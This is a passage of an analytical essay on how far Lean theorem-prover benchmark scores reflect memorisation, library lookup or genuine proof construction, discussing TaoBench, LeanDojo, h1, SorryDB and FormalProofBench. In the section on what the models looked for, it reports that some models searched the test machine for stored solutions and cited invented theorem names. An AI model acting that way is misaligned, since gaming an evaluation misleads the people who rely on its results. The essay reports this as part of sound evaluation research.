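Tao defines the limit the way most students learn it: for each ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that the function stays within ε of L at points less than δ from where the limit is taken. A prover takes the smaller of the δ that works for f and the δ that works for h, and gets L − ε < f ≤ g ≤ h < L + ε. Mathlib defines limits with filters, which are more general and abstract. The library has a squeeze principle for filters, but the prover must first translate the inequalities into the form this principle requires. The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. Still, the model failed 128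 times with a nearly matching theorem in the library, so having such a theorem doesn't guarantee that a prover can use it.

### Why the scores fall

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the main problem is poor generalisation to new definitions. The comparison supports this only in part, because several things change together between the two versions:

- The definitions and notation are new.
- The prompt is longer, since it has to contain them.
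- Mathlib's lemmas about the old definitions no longer apply directly, and the file omits most of the book's own lemmas about the new ones.
- The two Tao files printed in the paper import only parts of Mathlib, while their counterparts import all of it.

A person would also do worse after some of these changes. Someone fluent in Mathlib would need more time and make more mistakes if they had to prove a statement about a new kind of natural number without any lemmas about addition. That would not show that they had only ever recited proofs.

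Prompt length is probably not the main cause. Taylor and colleagues also tested the specialised provers on the theorem statements alone, with the local definitions hidden. Every prover's score fell, by between 2 and 19 points, whereas scores should have risen if the extra text had mainly been a distraction. On average, then, the definitions helped these provers, although Taylor and colleagues suggest that explicit definitions can be harmful.

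Goedel-Prover-V2-32B still solved 46 exercises without the definitions. Only 35 exercises have no local definitions, so it had to guess the meaning of terms in at least 11 of the 46. A manual review found that the definitions in such cases were few and close to Mathlib's, as with the rational numbers, and that the proofs often used Mathlib constructions to avoid the main difficulty of the exercise. These are unintended proofs in the sense used here, and they show that provers do take library shortcuts on textbook problems. The paper gives no count of such shortcuts, and the review covered only problems that the provers solved without the definitions, where shortcuts are likely to be unusually common.

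*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the fall could come from unfamiliar wording alone. The researchers rewrote each of the 488 miniF2F problems in 5 to 15 equivalent ways, for example by reordering terms, and used Lean to certify the equivalence. They kept the library and its definitions the same. With 64 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B without written reasoning proved 66.8% of the original test problems and 64.8% when given a randomly chosen rewording of each. The same model in the same mode lost 16.7 points on TaoBench. The problems differ, so the two drops are not strictly comparable, but changing the wording seems to lower the score much less than changing the definitions and removing the lemmas.

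The rewording experiment also gives weak evidence of memorisation. With eight attempts, the same prover's score fell by 2.0 points on miniF2F's test set and 7.3 on its validation set, which developers commonly use while building their models. Two older Goedel provers also lost 1 to 2 points more on the validation set than on the test set. Olejniczak and colleagues interpret the larger fall as dependence on wording used during the model's development. This is consistent with the training of its predecessor, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which included the validation problems. However, the differences are small, and rewording can make a problem easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Their paper includes problems that a prover failed 64 times in the original form but solved in all 16 attempts after a rewording.

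An extra version of each TaoBench exercise, with Tao's definitions and the lemmas his book proves before the exercise, would separate the two main explanations. The drop in score from the Mathlib version to this one would measure the effect of unfamiliar definitions, and any further drop on the existing version with Tao's definitions would measure the effect of missing lemmas. Until someone runs that test, TaoBench is good evidence that provers of 2025 depended on the library but weak evidence of why. It is even weaker evidence of verbatim recall, because a model that had memorised no proofs but had learned to build arguments from Mathlib's lemmas would also lose most of its points when those lemmas no longer applied.

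### Renaming everything in a small theory

Changing only the names avoids most of these problems. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, did this with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from the Peano axioms. Players prove 68 theorems in order, from simple facts about addition to ones about multiplication and inequalities. They can use only the theorems they have already proved and a short list of basic tactics.

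Li uses the term "architectural reasoning" for the ability to write proofs using only local definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. This means working without the meaning of familiar names such as `add` and `succ`, outside libraries such as Mathlib, or powerful tactics such as `simp` and `linarith`. The Natural Number Game already excludes the library and the powerful tactics, and Li's Obfuscated Natural Number Game also scrambles the names.

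The program scrambles names at six noise levels λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. It replaces each character with probability λ^2.5 and also inserts and deletes some characters. At level 0.4 it replaces about one character in ten, so many names remain readable. At level 0.8 it replaces more than half, and at level 1 the names are random strings. The prompt includes all the scrambled definitions and the earlier theorems. Each model attempted every theorem five times at each level, making 2,040 attempts in all.

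Li tested whether accuracy and response time varied across the six levels. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the noise level had no effect, and Li treats values below 0.05 as significant:

| Model | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
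| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | below 0.0001 |

Scrambling the names made the two general models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, significantly less accurate, but not the three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Li concludes that the general models rely on recognising familiar terms and that reasoning models can work from the logical structure.

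That is more than the p-values show. A result above 0.05 means that the test didn't detect a fall, but with only five runs at each level, it could easily have missed a modest one. GPT-5's p-value of 0.0863 is close to the threshold. P-values also don't measure the size of an effect. To show that reasoning models are more robust, Li would have to compare the size of the fall in the two groups, with a margin of error for the difference.

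All five models took significantly longer when the names were scrambled. Li calls this a "latency tax" and suggests that models have to reconstruct the context before they can reason in it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the delay is that random strings usually break into more tokens than ordinary words, so a model has to write more tokens to produce the same proof.

The renamed game also keeps the structure of arithmetic. It still has a starting object, an operation that gives the next object, an induction rule, and theorems in the usual order. A model could recognise this structure and recall a proof that a + b = b + a without seeing the word `add`. Li acknowledges the problem but reports that no model translated the scrambled terms back or mentioned Peano arithmetic in its output. This is only weak evidence that the models didn't recognise arithmetic, because written reasoning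 can be incomplete.

Li's experiment and TaoBench both gave models an unfamiliar theory of natural numbers, but only Li's supplied the earlier theorems as well as the definitions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no detectable loss of accuracy in Li's experiment, while the specialised provers solved neither of the two exercises from TaoBench's natural numbers chapter. This suggests that missing lemmas caused much of the provers' difficulty on TaoBench, but many of the game's theorems are easier than Tao's exercises, which may also explain the difference.

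### A change of language

The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 was a kind of renaming experiment, because it changed the syntax and thousands of names in the library while a great deal of Lean 3 code stayed online. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, collected failed attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, at 167 difficult miniF2F problems. In 50 cases the failed proof was written in Lean 3, which Lean 4 rejects even when the mathematics is sound.

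Li and Li then gave the model four new attempts at each problem. When it saw its own failed proof, it solved 8 of the 50, and it often failed because it repeated the old syntax. When it also saw Lean's error message, it solved 25. It solved about 21 when it started again without the failed proof, so the error message mainly undid the harm caused by showing the old proof. This suggests that the model first failed on many of these problems mainly because it had learned an outdated form of the language, rather than because it couldn't find an argument. Counting only the first failures would therefore underestimate its ability to prove theorems, just as a closed-book test can when a model forgets a lemma's name.

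### Keeping premises out of training

Researchers can also withhold material during training instead of at test time. Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) did this in *LeanDojo* with 98,734 theorems from the Lean 3 version of Mathlib. They noticed that splitting the theorems randomly into training and test sets makes the test too easy, because many theorems in Mathlib are nearly the same. For example, two lemmas about conjugation of quaternions (a four-dimensional number system) have the same one-line proof. If one is in the training set, a model can prove the other by copying.

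They therefore made a second division, called `novel_premises`. Every test theorem in it has a human-written proof that uses at least one premise (a lemma or definition) that no training proof uses. The two quaternion lemmas both rest on the same earlier result, so under this rule they can't end up on opposite sides if that result is new to the test set. The scores, with one attempt of up to ten minutes per theorem, were much lower:

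| Method | Random division | Novel premises | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver, which retrieves lemmas from the library | 51.2% | 26.3% | 24.9 |
| The same kind of model without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% | 21.6 |
| `tidy`, a tactic that uses fixed rules | 23.8% | 5.3% | 18.5 |

ReProver's fall of about 25 points doesn't measure how much of its success came from memorising similar proofs, because the theorems in the second test set are also harder. `tidy` and GPT-4, in the last two rows, must have done worse mainly for that reason. `tidy` doesn't learn anything, so it can't have memorised a training set, yet it lost more than three quarters of its successes. Yang and colleagues did not train GPT-4 on either division, so the premises that were new to ReProver were no newer to GPT-4 than the rest. ReProver's fall is somewhat larger in points, but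 there is no clean way to subtract the effect of difficulty, because the methods started from such different levels.

Between the two trained models, retrieval added 3.6 points on the random division and 3.1 on novel premises. This is also less favourable to retrieval than one might expect, because a model that looks lemmas up should have its greatest advantage when the necessary lemma is missing from its training proofs.

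This design no longer works for most leading provers, which have usually trained on public copies of Mathlib before anyone divides it up. A more recent design withholds similar proofs during the test. Prosa, the Rocq library, often contains proofs of nearly the same lemma for several kinds of scheduler. For 65 lemmas already in the library, the ProsaBuddy researchers gave their agent only the files each one needed in order to compile, so that it could not find and adapt the original proof or a similar one. The agent proved 53, including 7 of the 15 with the longest original proofs, each more than 100 tactics long. It could not have copied these proofs from the files, although the underlying model, GPT-5.4, may have seen the public Prosa library in training.

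### Returning to the familiar version

A model that has learned a problem well may keep answering the familiar version after someone changes it. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, looked for this in a translation task. They took problems with written proofs from miniF2F and from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and changed one number or symbol in either the statement or the proof. They then asked seven models to translate the altered text into Lean.

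When the change was in the proof, five of the models restored the original in more than 90% of the classifiable outputs in nearly every set. The two systems built for translating proofs restored it less often, but still in more than half of cases. One altered proof included an instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², but the translation had 4 = 2².

Any competent reader would make that correction, so it is not evidence of memory. Changes to the statement are a better test, because a different number may give a different problem. Most of the models followed these changes more often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in 73% to 86% of its classifiable outputs, depending on the dataset and the type of change. Gui and colleagues describe this as consistent with recalling the original problem or working it out again.

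The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because each altered text had exactly one change. When the statement was changed, the accompanying proof still argued for the original, so a model could infer the original statement from it. The prompt also asked for Lean code that compiles, which is easier to supply for a true statement than for one the change made false. A version without the proof would be a better test of memory.

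An ordinary Lean benchmark fixes the formal statement, and the kernel rejects a proof of anything else, so a model gets no credit for proving the familiar version of an altered problem. A model that fails on an altered problem may therefore have written a correct proof of the original. An experimenter can check this by running the rejected proof against the original statement.

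## Tests on problems newer than the training data

An experimenter can test a model on a problem written after the model's developer collected its training data, so the model can't have memorised a solution. The experimenter only needs to know when the problem was written and when the data was collected, so the test works even for models whose training data is secret.

### What a date cut-off rules out

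Suppose the exercise about primes that leave remainder 5 on division by 6 were new. A model trained last year could not have been trained on a solution to it, but could still finish in a few lines by recalling and citing Dirichlet's theorem. A date cut-off therefore rules out a memorized solution to the problem, but not library lookup.

The experimenter also has to choose the right dates for the problem and the model. A problem, its informal solution, its Lean statement and its Lean proof may appear years apart, so a new benchmark can consist of old problems. PutnamBench appeared in 2024, but many of its problems are decades old. For the model, the relevant date is the end of its training data, which comes some time before its release. A problem that first appears after the release is safe to use, as long as the model can't search the web for a solution during the test.

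New competition problems can also resemble old ones, so a model trained on thousands of olympiad solutions may reuse a trick from one of them. Human contestants also prepare by studying past solutions.

### New problems and a growing library

Mathlib keeps growing after a benchmark is published. When contributors added Dirichlet's theorem, several textbook exercises became solvable by looking it up. A later prover may therefore score higher on the same problems even if it is no better at constructing arguments. An experimenter could measure this effect by running the same prover with the old and new versions of the library, as long as the statements compile in both. The prover would have to search for the newest theorems or guess their names, as in the 2021 test on later Mathlib theorems.

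To limit lookup, Cao, Qiu and colleagues chose 110 theorems for *Live Lean Triathlon* for which they could find no formal proof. They searched public Lean repositories and a community list of formalised theorems, and flag any theorem that someone formalises later. They plan to add 20 statements every six months, partly to keep up with Mathlib. But 93 of the 110 theorems come from Wikipedia and related lists of notable theorems, so models' training data probably discusses many of them and may include proofs in ordinary language.

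A Lean proof can be new even when its argument is not. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the three-dimensional conjecture. Mathematicians and AI agents wrote most of the proof within half a month, mainly following a book of more than 500 pages by John Morgan and Gang Tian. Turning such a book into Lean takes a lot of work, but the main ideas come from the book.

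### The h1 loop and its results

The most useful dated results come from h1, the proving loop that Moalla and colleagues described in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a Lean file containing the statement and edits it, using Lean's feedback. Between edits it can search Mathlib, inspect definitions and test fragments of code.
2. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, SafeVerify checks it.
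3. If SafeVerify rejects it, a language model summarises the attempt, including any lemmas Lean has accepted and any useful names. The prover continues from the current file with this summary.

The loop doesn't tell the model how to divide a problem into lemmas or what to try first. One PutnamBench proof took 1,123 rounds. The main results differ a great deal in what the model could have seen:

| Test | Model | Solved | What was public when the model came out |
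|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 12 of 12 | The problems, for five days |
| IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | Nothing, as far as the dates show |
| PutnamBench | GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 | Most problems and informal solutions, often for decades |
| Formal Conjectures, solved sample | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 100 | Informal solutions to many or all of them |
| Formal Conjectures, open problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 236 | Many of the conjectures, but no known solutions |

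GPT-5.2 almost certainly had not trained on solutions to the 2025 Putnam. Students sat the exam on December 6 and OpenAI released the model on December 11, but a company needs longer than five days to train and test a model. Moalla and colleagues list GPT-5.2 among the models that predate "the problems or their solutions", which is not quite right by release date. The model solved each problem in a single run, at a total cost of $565, including $81.52 for problem A5. The developers of another system, Numina, had designed a special workflow for A5, with several cooperating agents and a budget of $1,000.

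GPT-5.6 Sol launched on July 9, 2026, and the Lean statements of that year's IMO problems date from July 17. The model solved all six problems for about $8 each. Since h1 has no web search, it could not look up solutions during the test.

Both results are imprecise estimates of how often these models solve new problems. If one treats each competition as a random sample of similar problems, the true success rate could be as low as 61% after six successes out of six, and as low as 78% after twelve out of twelve, at the 95% confidence level.

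A better test for memorisation is to compare one model's results on old and new problems of the same type. The h1 results allow a rough comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, before the competition. It solved 7 of the 12 new Putnam problems (58%) and 61 of 100 problems from PutnamBench. These similar rates are at most weak evidence that memorised solutions helped little, because the new problems cost an average of $119 each, while the 61 successes came within a limit of $20 per problem. Twelve problems are also too few to detect even a large difference. The comparison would be much more informative with equal budgets and several years of new problems.

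Moalla and colleagues use PutnamBench mainly to compare costs. They also ran GPT-5.5 eight more times on each of the two problems it had missed. After PutnamBench's maintainers corrected the statement of one problem, GPT-5.5 solved it in seven of the eight attempts. It solved the other problem only once.

An appendix charts the release dates of the models and benchmarks, but Moalla and colleagues caution that these dates don't establish what was in a company's private training data. Some benchmark dates are those of the first saved version in a code repository, which may differ from the public release date. They acknowledge that they can't measure how much exposure to benchmarks in training helped the closed models.

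They also don't report how many accepted proofs relied on a matching library theorem. They screened proofs only for validity. SafeVerify's ban on `native_decide` made them discard 35 accepted proofs from AxProverBase, a comparison system, but a one-line citation of Mathlib would pass the screening. Organisers of the Putnam and the IMO try to avoid problems that follow directly from well-known theorems, so probably few of the 18 new problems have a match in the library. Someone could check this by reading the 18 proofs.

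### What the models looked for

The h1 experiments also give some evidence of how much models depend on looking things up. The two drops described earlier were from 69 problems to 49 on PutnamBench for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 63 to 49 on FATE-X for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both drops came from removing several tools at once, and removing any one tool from the full set lowered the count by at most four problems.

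With the tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved all 49 problems it had solved without them, plus 20 more. On those 49, it could recall what the tools would have provided, work it out from Lean's error messages, or do without it. Even without the tools, the model could write `exact?` in its proof file to have Lean search the library, so the test was not strictly closed-book. The problems in both benchmarks were also public before the models came out, so the experiment doesn't rule out memorised solutions.

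Some models used the scratch-code tool to search the test machine's files for a stored solution instead of doing the mathematics. The prompt in h1 also warns models against inventing a name, such as the problem's name followed by `_true` or `_proved`, and citing it in case a finished proof already exists under that name.

Moalla and colleagues ran the tests on isolated machines that contained no solutions, so searching for one couldn't succeed. They then told the models this in the prompt and directed them to look for supporting lemmas instead. They also instructed the model that summarises each attempt to record searches for solutions as dead ends, so the prover wouldn't repeat them in the next round.

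This behaviour suggests that a prover will take a shortcut when one is available, though it isn't evidence that the accepted proofs came from lookup. h1's prompt explicitly allows one shortcut by instructing the model to search Mathlib, when a proof looks long, for existing results that would shorten it. The instruction is sensible if the goal is to get a proof, but it means that h1's scores don't separate lookup from construction.

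### Unfinished proofs from real projects

A competition produces only a few new problems a year. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger supply, the gaps that people mark with `sorry` in their own Lean projects. A program collects these gaps from 78 projects on GitHub, and a prover has to fill them.

The snapshot from January 2026 has 5,663 tasks. Letson and colleagues tested provers on 1,000 of them, choosing recent ones while spreading the selection across projects:

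| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of Lean tactics | 8.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 32 attempts | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.2, 32 attempts | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 32 attempts | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 16 rounds with Lean's error messages | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, the same with library search | 30.3% |
| All methods together | 35.7% |

GPT-5.2 solved only 13.2% of the SorryDB tasks, although with h1 it solved every Putnam 2025 problem. Much of the difference may come from the method, since on SorryDB it wrote separate answers without seeing Lean's error messages. The two sets of problems also differ in kind, and nobody knows how many of the SorryDB tasks are provable, because a project's unfinished statements may be false.

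Even recent gaps can have a matching theorem in Mathlib. Of the tactics in the fixed list, `exact?` solved the most tasks that no other tactic could, mainly in teaching projects. Letson and colleagues explain that a single library lemma often finishes the exercises in these projects. A program that has memorised nothing can therefore solve some new problems just by searching the library.

Other tasks required the prover to construct a proof itself. One, from a project on Brownian motion (a model of random movement), was to show that if a path is continuous from the right and has limits from the left, the square of its norm has both properties too. With library search, Gemini 3 Flash cited a lemma that does not exist. Without search, it proved both properties directly from the project's definition, using general facts about limits. It solved six tasks without search that it missed with search,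 though it did better overall with search.

SorryDB also has a leakage problem, because a `sorry` marks a gap in one file, and the problem may already be solved elsewhere. The January snapshot includes all 488 miniF2F problems from a public Lean repository, and 20 of them are in the test sample. Lean solutions to many miniF2F problems had been public for years. The snapshot records when someone added each `sorry`, so researchers can select those newer than a model's training data. But that date doesn't show when someone first proved the result on paper or in another Lean project.

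As a snapshot ages, contributors fill its gaps in public, and developers may then train new models on the completed proofs. Letson and colleagues plan a new snapshot every six months and propose checking whether a goal appeared in earlier snapshots or in known training sets. This check compares exact goals, so it would miss a reworded version or a more general theorem.

### Proofs of open problems

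An open problem is a stronger test than a new competition problem because it has no known solution. Mathlib is also unlikely to contain a theorem that settles a conjecture specialists have studied for years, since someone would probably have noticed. If Lean accepts a model's proof of such a conjecture, the model can hardly have recited the argument or looked up the answer.

The argument is weaker for obscure problems, where a known theorem may imply the answer without anyone having noticed. The eight problems that GPT-5.6 Sol settled with h1 come from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures stated in Lean, and include several obscure ones. One is about colouring the numbers from 1 to N with two colours. If N is large enough, every colouring contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour, and the model proved that the smallest such N grows faster than 2^k. Two others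 were conjectures about graphs, which the model proved after Moalla and colleagues corrected the Lean statements.

A problem can also be listed as open when it has already been solved. According to the website Live in the Future, an earlier announcement that an OpenAI model had solved open problems left by Erdős turned out within days to be wrong, because the solutions were already in the literature.

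OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) concerns better-known problems. Its results include a construction of non-sofic groups, which settles a central question in group theory, and better upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. The model first found the arguments, people used it to turn them into papers, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. The model had therefore found the main idea before it wrote each formal proof, which is largely a translation of its own earlier work.

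In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it, meaning that there is a smooth map between them whose inverse is also smooth. A single counterexample, called an exotic sphere, is enough to disprove it.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal theorem is the negation of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The proof compiled in a public build with only Lean's standard axioms and no gaps. It uses a count of objects called monopoles to show that one particular space is exotic, while the main paper uses an invariant called Khovanov homology. The Lean proof does not cover the further result that there are infinitely many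 exotic spheres.

Formal Conjectures also has a version of this conjecture, which h1 had already disproved because the statement left out the Hausdorff condition. This condition requires that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Without it, the statement also covered spaces that nobody meant to include, and one of these gave a short disproof. Lean accepts both proofs, but only OpenAI's resolves the conjecture mathematicians intended.

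Even the proof of a famous open problem can draw heavily on earlier work. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) writes that the Khovanov argument follows a programme that Morrison helped develop and uses objects that Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined. The model could have learned the programme from their papers, but it still had to carry the programme through to an exotic sphere, which nobody had done. As of December 5, there was no Lean proof of this argument.

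Other AI proofs have raised questions about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes a mathematician, Wood, who found that an AI proof of an Erdős problem contained ideas very similar to those in earlier papers it did not credit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

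Such disputes matter because a model may have seen most of the ideas in a proof even if nobody had published the proof itself, and a date cut-off can't exclude this. But recall alone would have to account for the whole argument, including the steps that connect the known ideas. For the exotic sphere, there was apparently no finished argument to recall. At least some AI proofs therefore involve construction, meaning that the model builds the main argument from results that don't already contain it.

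### Why these proofs don't give a rate

It is much harder to tell how often provers solve ordinary benchmark problems by constructing an argument, because even a prover that can construct a hard one doesn't need to when a library theorem finishes the problem in one line.

The systems and budgets also differ. An unreleased model found the exotic spheres, and Moalla and colleagues cite OpenAI's account that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on an IMO problem cost about $8. Successes on open problems receive far more publicity than failures. The h1 paper is unusual in reporting how many open problems its model attempted, and the model settled about 3% of them.

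The same model solved 78% of the sample of conjectures that already had solutions. Solved problems tend to be easier than open ones, and some of the open conjectures may be unprovable as stated, so recall can't be assumed to explain the whole gap.

Putnam and IMO problems are closer to what most Lean benchmarks contain. The models solved 18 new ones, so they probably constructed many of their proofs of older competition problems too, even if memorised solutions helped with some. This inference doesn't extend to a benchmark of textbook exercises such as ProofNet, because Mathlib often contains the exercise itself or a stronger theorem.

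## What a benchmark score supports

The argument against taking benchmark scores at face value is strongest for textbook exercises. It has four steps:

1. People offer the score as evidence that a prover can construct arguments in new mathematics.
2. Some of the accepted proofs are library lookups.
3. Success at lookup is a poor guide to success at construction.
4. The score therefore overstates the prover's ability to construct arguments.

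### Objections and replies

Benchmark authors can object that they claim less than the first step supposes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the ProofBench results, accurately describes the scores as a measure of formally verified correctness, which implies nothing about how a model found its proofs. Vals AI presents strong results as progress towards systems that help mathematicians formalise and check their work, and such systems should certainly cite theorems. But Vals AI also treats the benchmark as a test of whether a model can stay correct through chains of reasoning. Ravi and colleagues, in their paper on the same benchmark, suggest that success could speed up the formalisation of research-level mathematics. Research often needs results that the library lacks, so that prediction depends on models constructing results as well as looking them up.

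Lookups might also be too rare to matter. No major Lean benchmark appears to publish a count of them, although FormalProofBench includes some by design and the TaoBench reviewers found library shortcuts. It is still possible to work out how much damage they could do. Let s be a prover's score and L the share of problems it can finish by lookup. If it solves all of those, then:

```
success rate on the other problems = (s − L) / (1 − L)

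overstatement = s − (s − L) / (1 − L)
              = L × (1 − s) / (1 − L)
```

For a prover that scores 50%, the overstatement is about 3 points if 5% of the problems are lookups and 21 points if 30% are. For a prover that scores 99%, it is less than half a point even if 30% are lookups. The objection therefore holds for competition problems and for nearly perfect scores, but not for a middling score on textbook exercises.

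Models that are strong at one kind of task tend to be strong at others, which is a reason to doubt the third step. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks from advanced mathematical sources. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the one with the higher total solved at least 95% of the tasks the other solved. This shows that the same tasks were hard for the models, but not that success at lookup carries over to construction.

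Comparing two benchmarks is more informative. Eight of those models also appear on the ProofBench leaderboard, whose problems are mostly expressible and provable with existing Mathlib, whereas Arnal and colleagues chose material that Mathlib doesn't directly cover:

| Model | ProofBench | AutoformBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 53% |
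| Kimi K3 | 87% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 53% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 tie on ProofBench but are 20 points apart on AutoformBench. Kimi K3 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 33 points on ProofBench but trails it by 4 on AutoformBench.

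Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and neither benchmark isolates one skill. Some ProofBench problems, for example, also need long constructions. The limits differ too. AutoformBench's budget of up to $200 per task favours models that make slow progress, whereas ProofBench stops a model after 40 turns. The comparison supports a moderate version of the third step, that a score on problems close to the library gives some indication, but not a reliable one, of results on problems further from it.

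The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that provers do better on lookup problems than on the rest. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's problems are lookups, and a prover solves 20% of those and 50% of the others. Its score is 41%, which understates its ability to construct arguments. This could easily happen if the matching theorems are newer than the prover's training data and the prover searches the library badly.

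A prover can also lose points for reasons unrelated to either skill. According to Vals AI, nearly every proof DeepSeek V4 submits is correct, but it scores only 16% because it usually runs out of turns before submitting one. Misformalised statements can also raise or lower a score. A score therefore doesn't measure construction, and whether it is too high or too low depends on the benchmark and the prover.

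### The case for counting lookup

Many people who use provers would not want to penalize lookup, because mathematicians cite theorems all the time. For example, a number theorist who needs infinitely many primes that leave remainder 2 on division by 5 cites Dirichlet's theorem, and a referee would object if the paper proved it again.

Finding the right theorem is also a skill. The user may not know its name, and Mathlib may state it so generally that its relevance is hard to see. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed 128 times to prove the squeeze theorem in Mathlib's language, although the library has a nearly matching result. A practical assistant should be good at finding such results, because a prover that rebuilds them costs more to run and produces longer files that someone has to maintain.

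On this view, the idea of an unintended proof applies only to teaching. An instructor sets the exercise about n² − 1 so that students practise factorisation, but a prover does not need the practice, so it matters only whether it can prove the statement.

Six people with substantial Lean experience chose and formalised the 200 problems in FormalProofBench, mostly from qualifying exams and textbooks. They required that each problem could be stated and proved with the Mathlib of the time. At least one other person then reviewed each problem. Of the 200, 56 are in real analysis and 34 in probability, and the rest are in subjects such as number theory, logic and algebraic geometry.

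A model receives each problem in words and in Lean, and has 40 turns with up to six tool calls in each. It can search Mathlib with Loogle, run Lean code and submit a proof. Ravi and colleagues accept that, when a problem rests on a theorem recently added to Mathlib, a model could in principle prove the theorem again instead of looking it up. They don't report how many such problems there are.

In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 33.5% of the problems, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5%. Searching the library with Loogle was much less useful to the models than running code, and models that ran more code tended to do somewhat better. Searching a lot was therefore not enough, even on a benchmark that deliberately includes lookup.

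Two sample problems show how different the tasks behind one percentage can be. An exercise from Vakil's algebraic geometry textbook concerns schemes, the basic objects of that subject, and a condition on them called separatedness. The exercise is to show that a scheme over a ring A is separated over A exactly when it is separated over the integers. GPT-5.2's proof combines three facts that Mathlib already has:

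- The map from A's own scheme to that of the integers is separated.
- If two maps are separated, so is the map that applies one after the other.
- If the combined map is separated, so is the first of the two.

This is close to lookup, although the model had to connect these facts. Claude Opus 4.5 found the same theorems and argument but lost the point because Lean could not infer one of the separatedness conditions from what Claude had written.

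The other problem comes from Dembo's lecture notes on probability. The exercise is to prove that a finite measure-like function is additive for infinitely many disjoint sets, given that it is additive for any two and that its values tend to zero along any decreasing sequence of sets with empty intersection. Claude Opus 4.5 split the infinite union into the first n sets and a remainder, showed that the remainders shrink to the empty set, and took a limit. Its proof is over 100 lines long and mostly construction. Gemini 3 Pro tried the same argument but mixed lemmas about real numbers with lemmas about non-negative ones, and Lean rejected the proof.

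Four entrants had perfect scores on Vals AI's leaderboard of October 29, 2026: the language models Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and the proving system AlephProver. Sonnet 5.5 averaged 56 cents per problem. The change of version in between is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 33.5% to 100%, because the rise is so large.

### Two provers and two questions

Someone choosing an assistant for work in Lean wants to know how often it will finish a proof with the whole library available. An overall benchmark score estimates this reasonably well if the problems resemble that person's work. Predicting how a prover will do in a field that Mathlib barely covers requires its success rate on problems with no matching theorem in the library. Much of the disagreement about lookup arises because these are different measurements.

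The following example is invented. A benchmark has 30 lookup problems and 70 construction problems, and two provers attempt all of them:

| | Lookup problems | Construction problems | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover A | 95% | 40% | 56.5% |
| Prover B | 60% | 50% | 53.0% |

Prover A scores 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5, and B scores 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53. A would be the better assistant for someone whose work has the same mix of problems, but B is better at construction.

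The ranking depends on the benchmark's mix of lookup and construction problems. A scores 35 points higher than B on lookup problems and 10 points lower on construction problems, so it leads only if lookups make up more than 10/45, or about 22%, of the benchmark. If they made up 10%, B would lead by 51 to 45.5.

A reader who has only the overall scores can't work out A's and B's success rates on construction problems, even knowing that 30% of the problems are lookups. A's overall score of 56.5% is compatible with a success rate on construction problems anywhere from 38% to 81%, and B's 53% with one anywhere from 33% to 76%. If 30% of FormalProofBench's problems were lookups, the early score of 33.5% would be compatible with rates from 5% to 48%.

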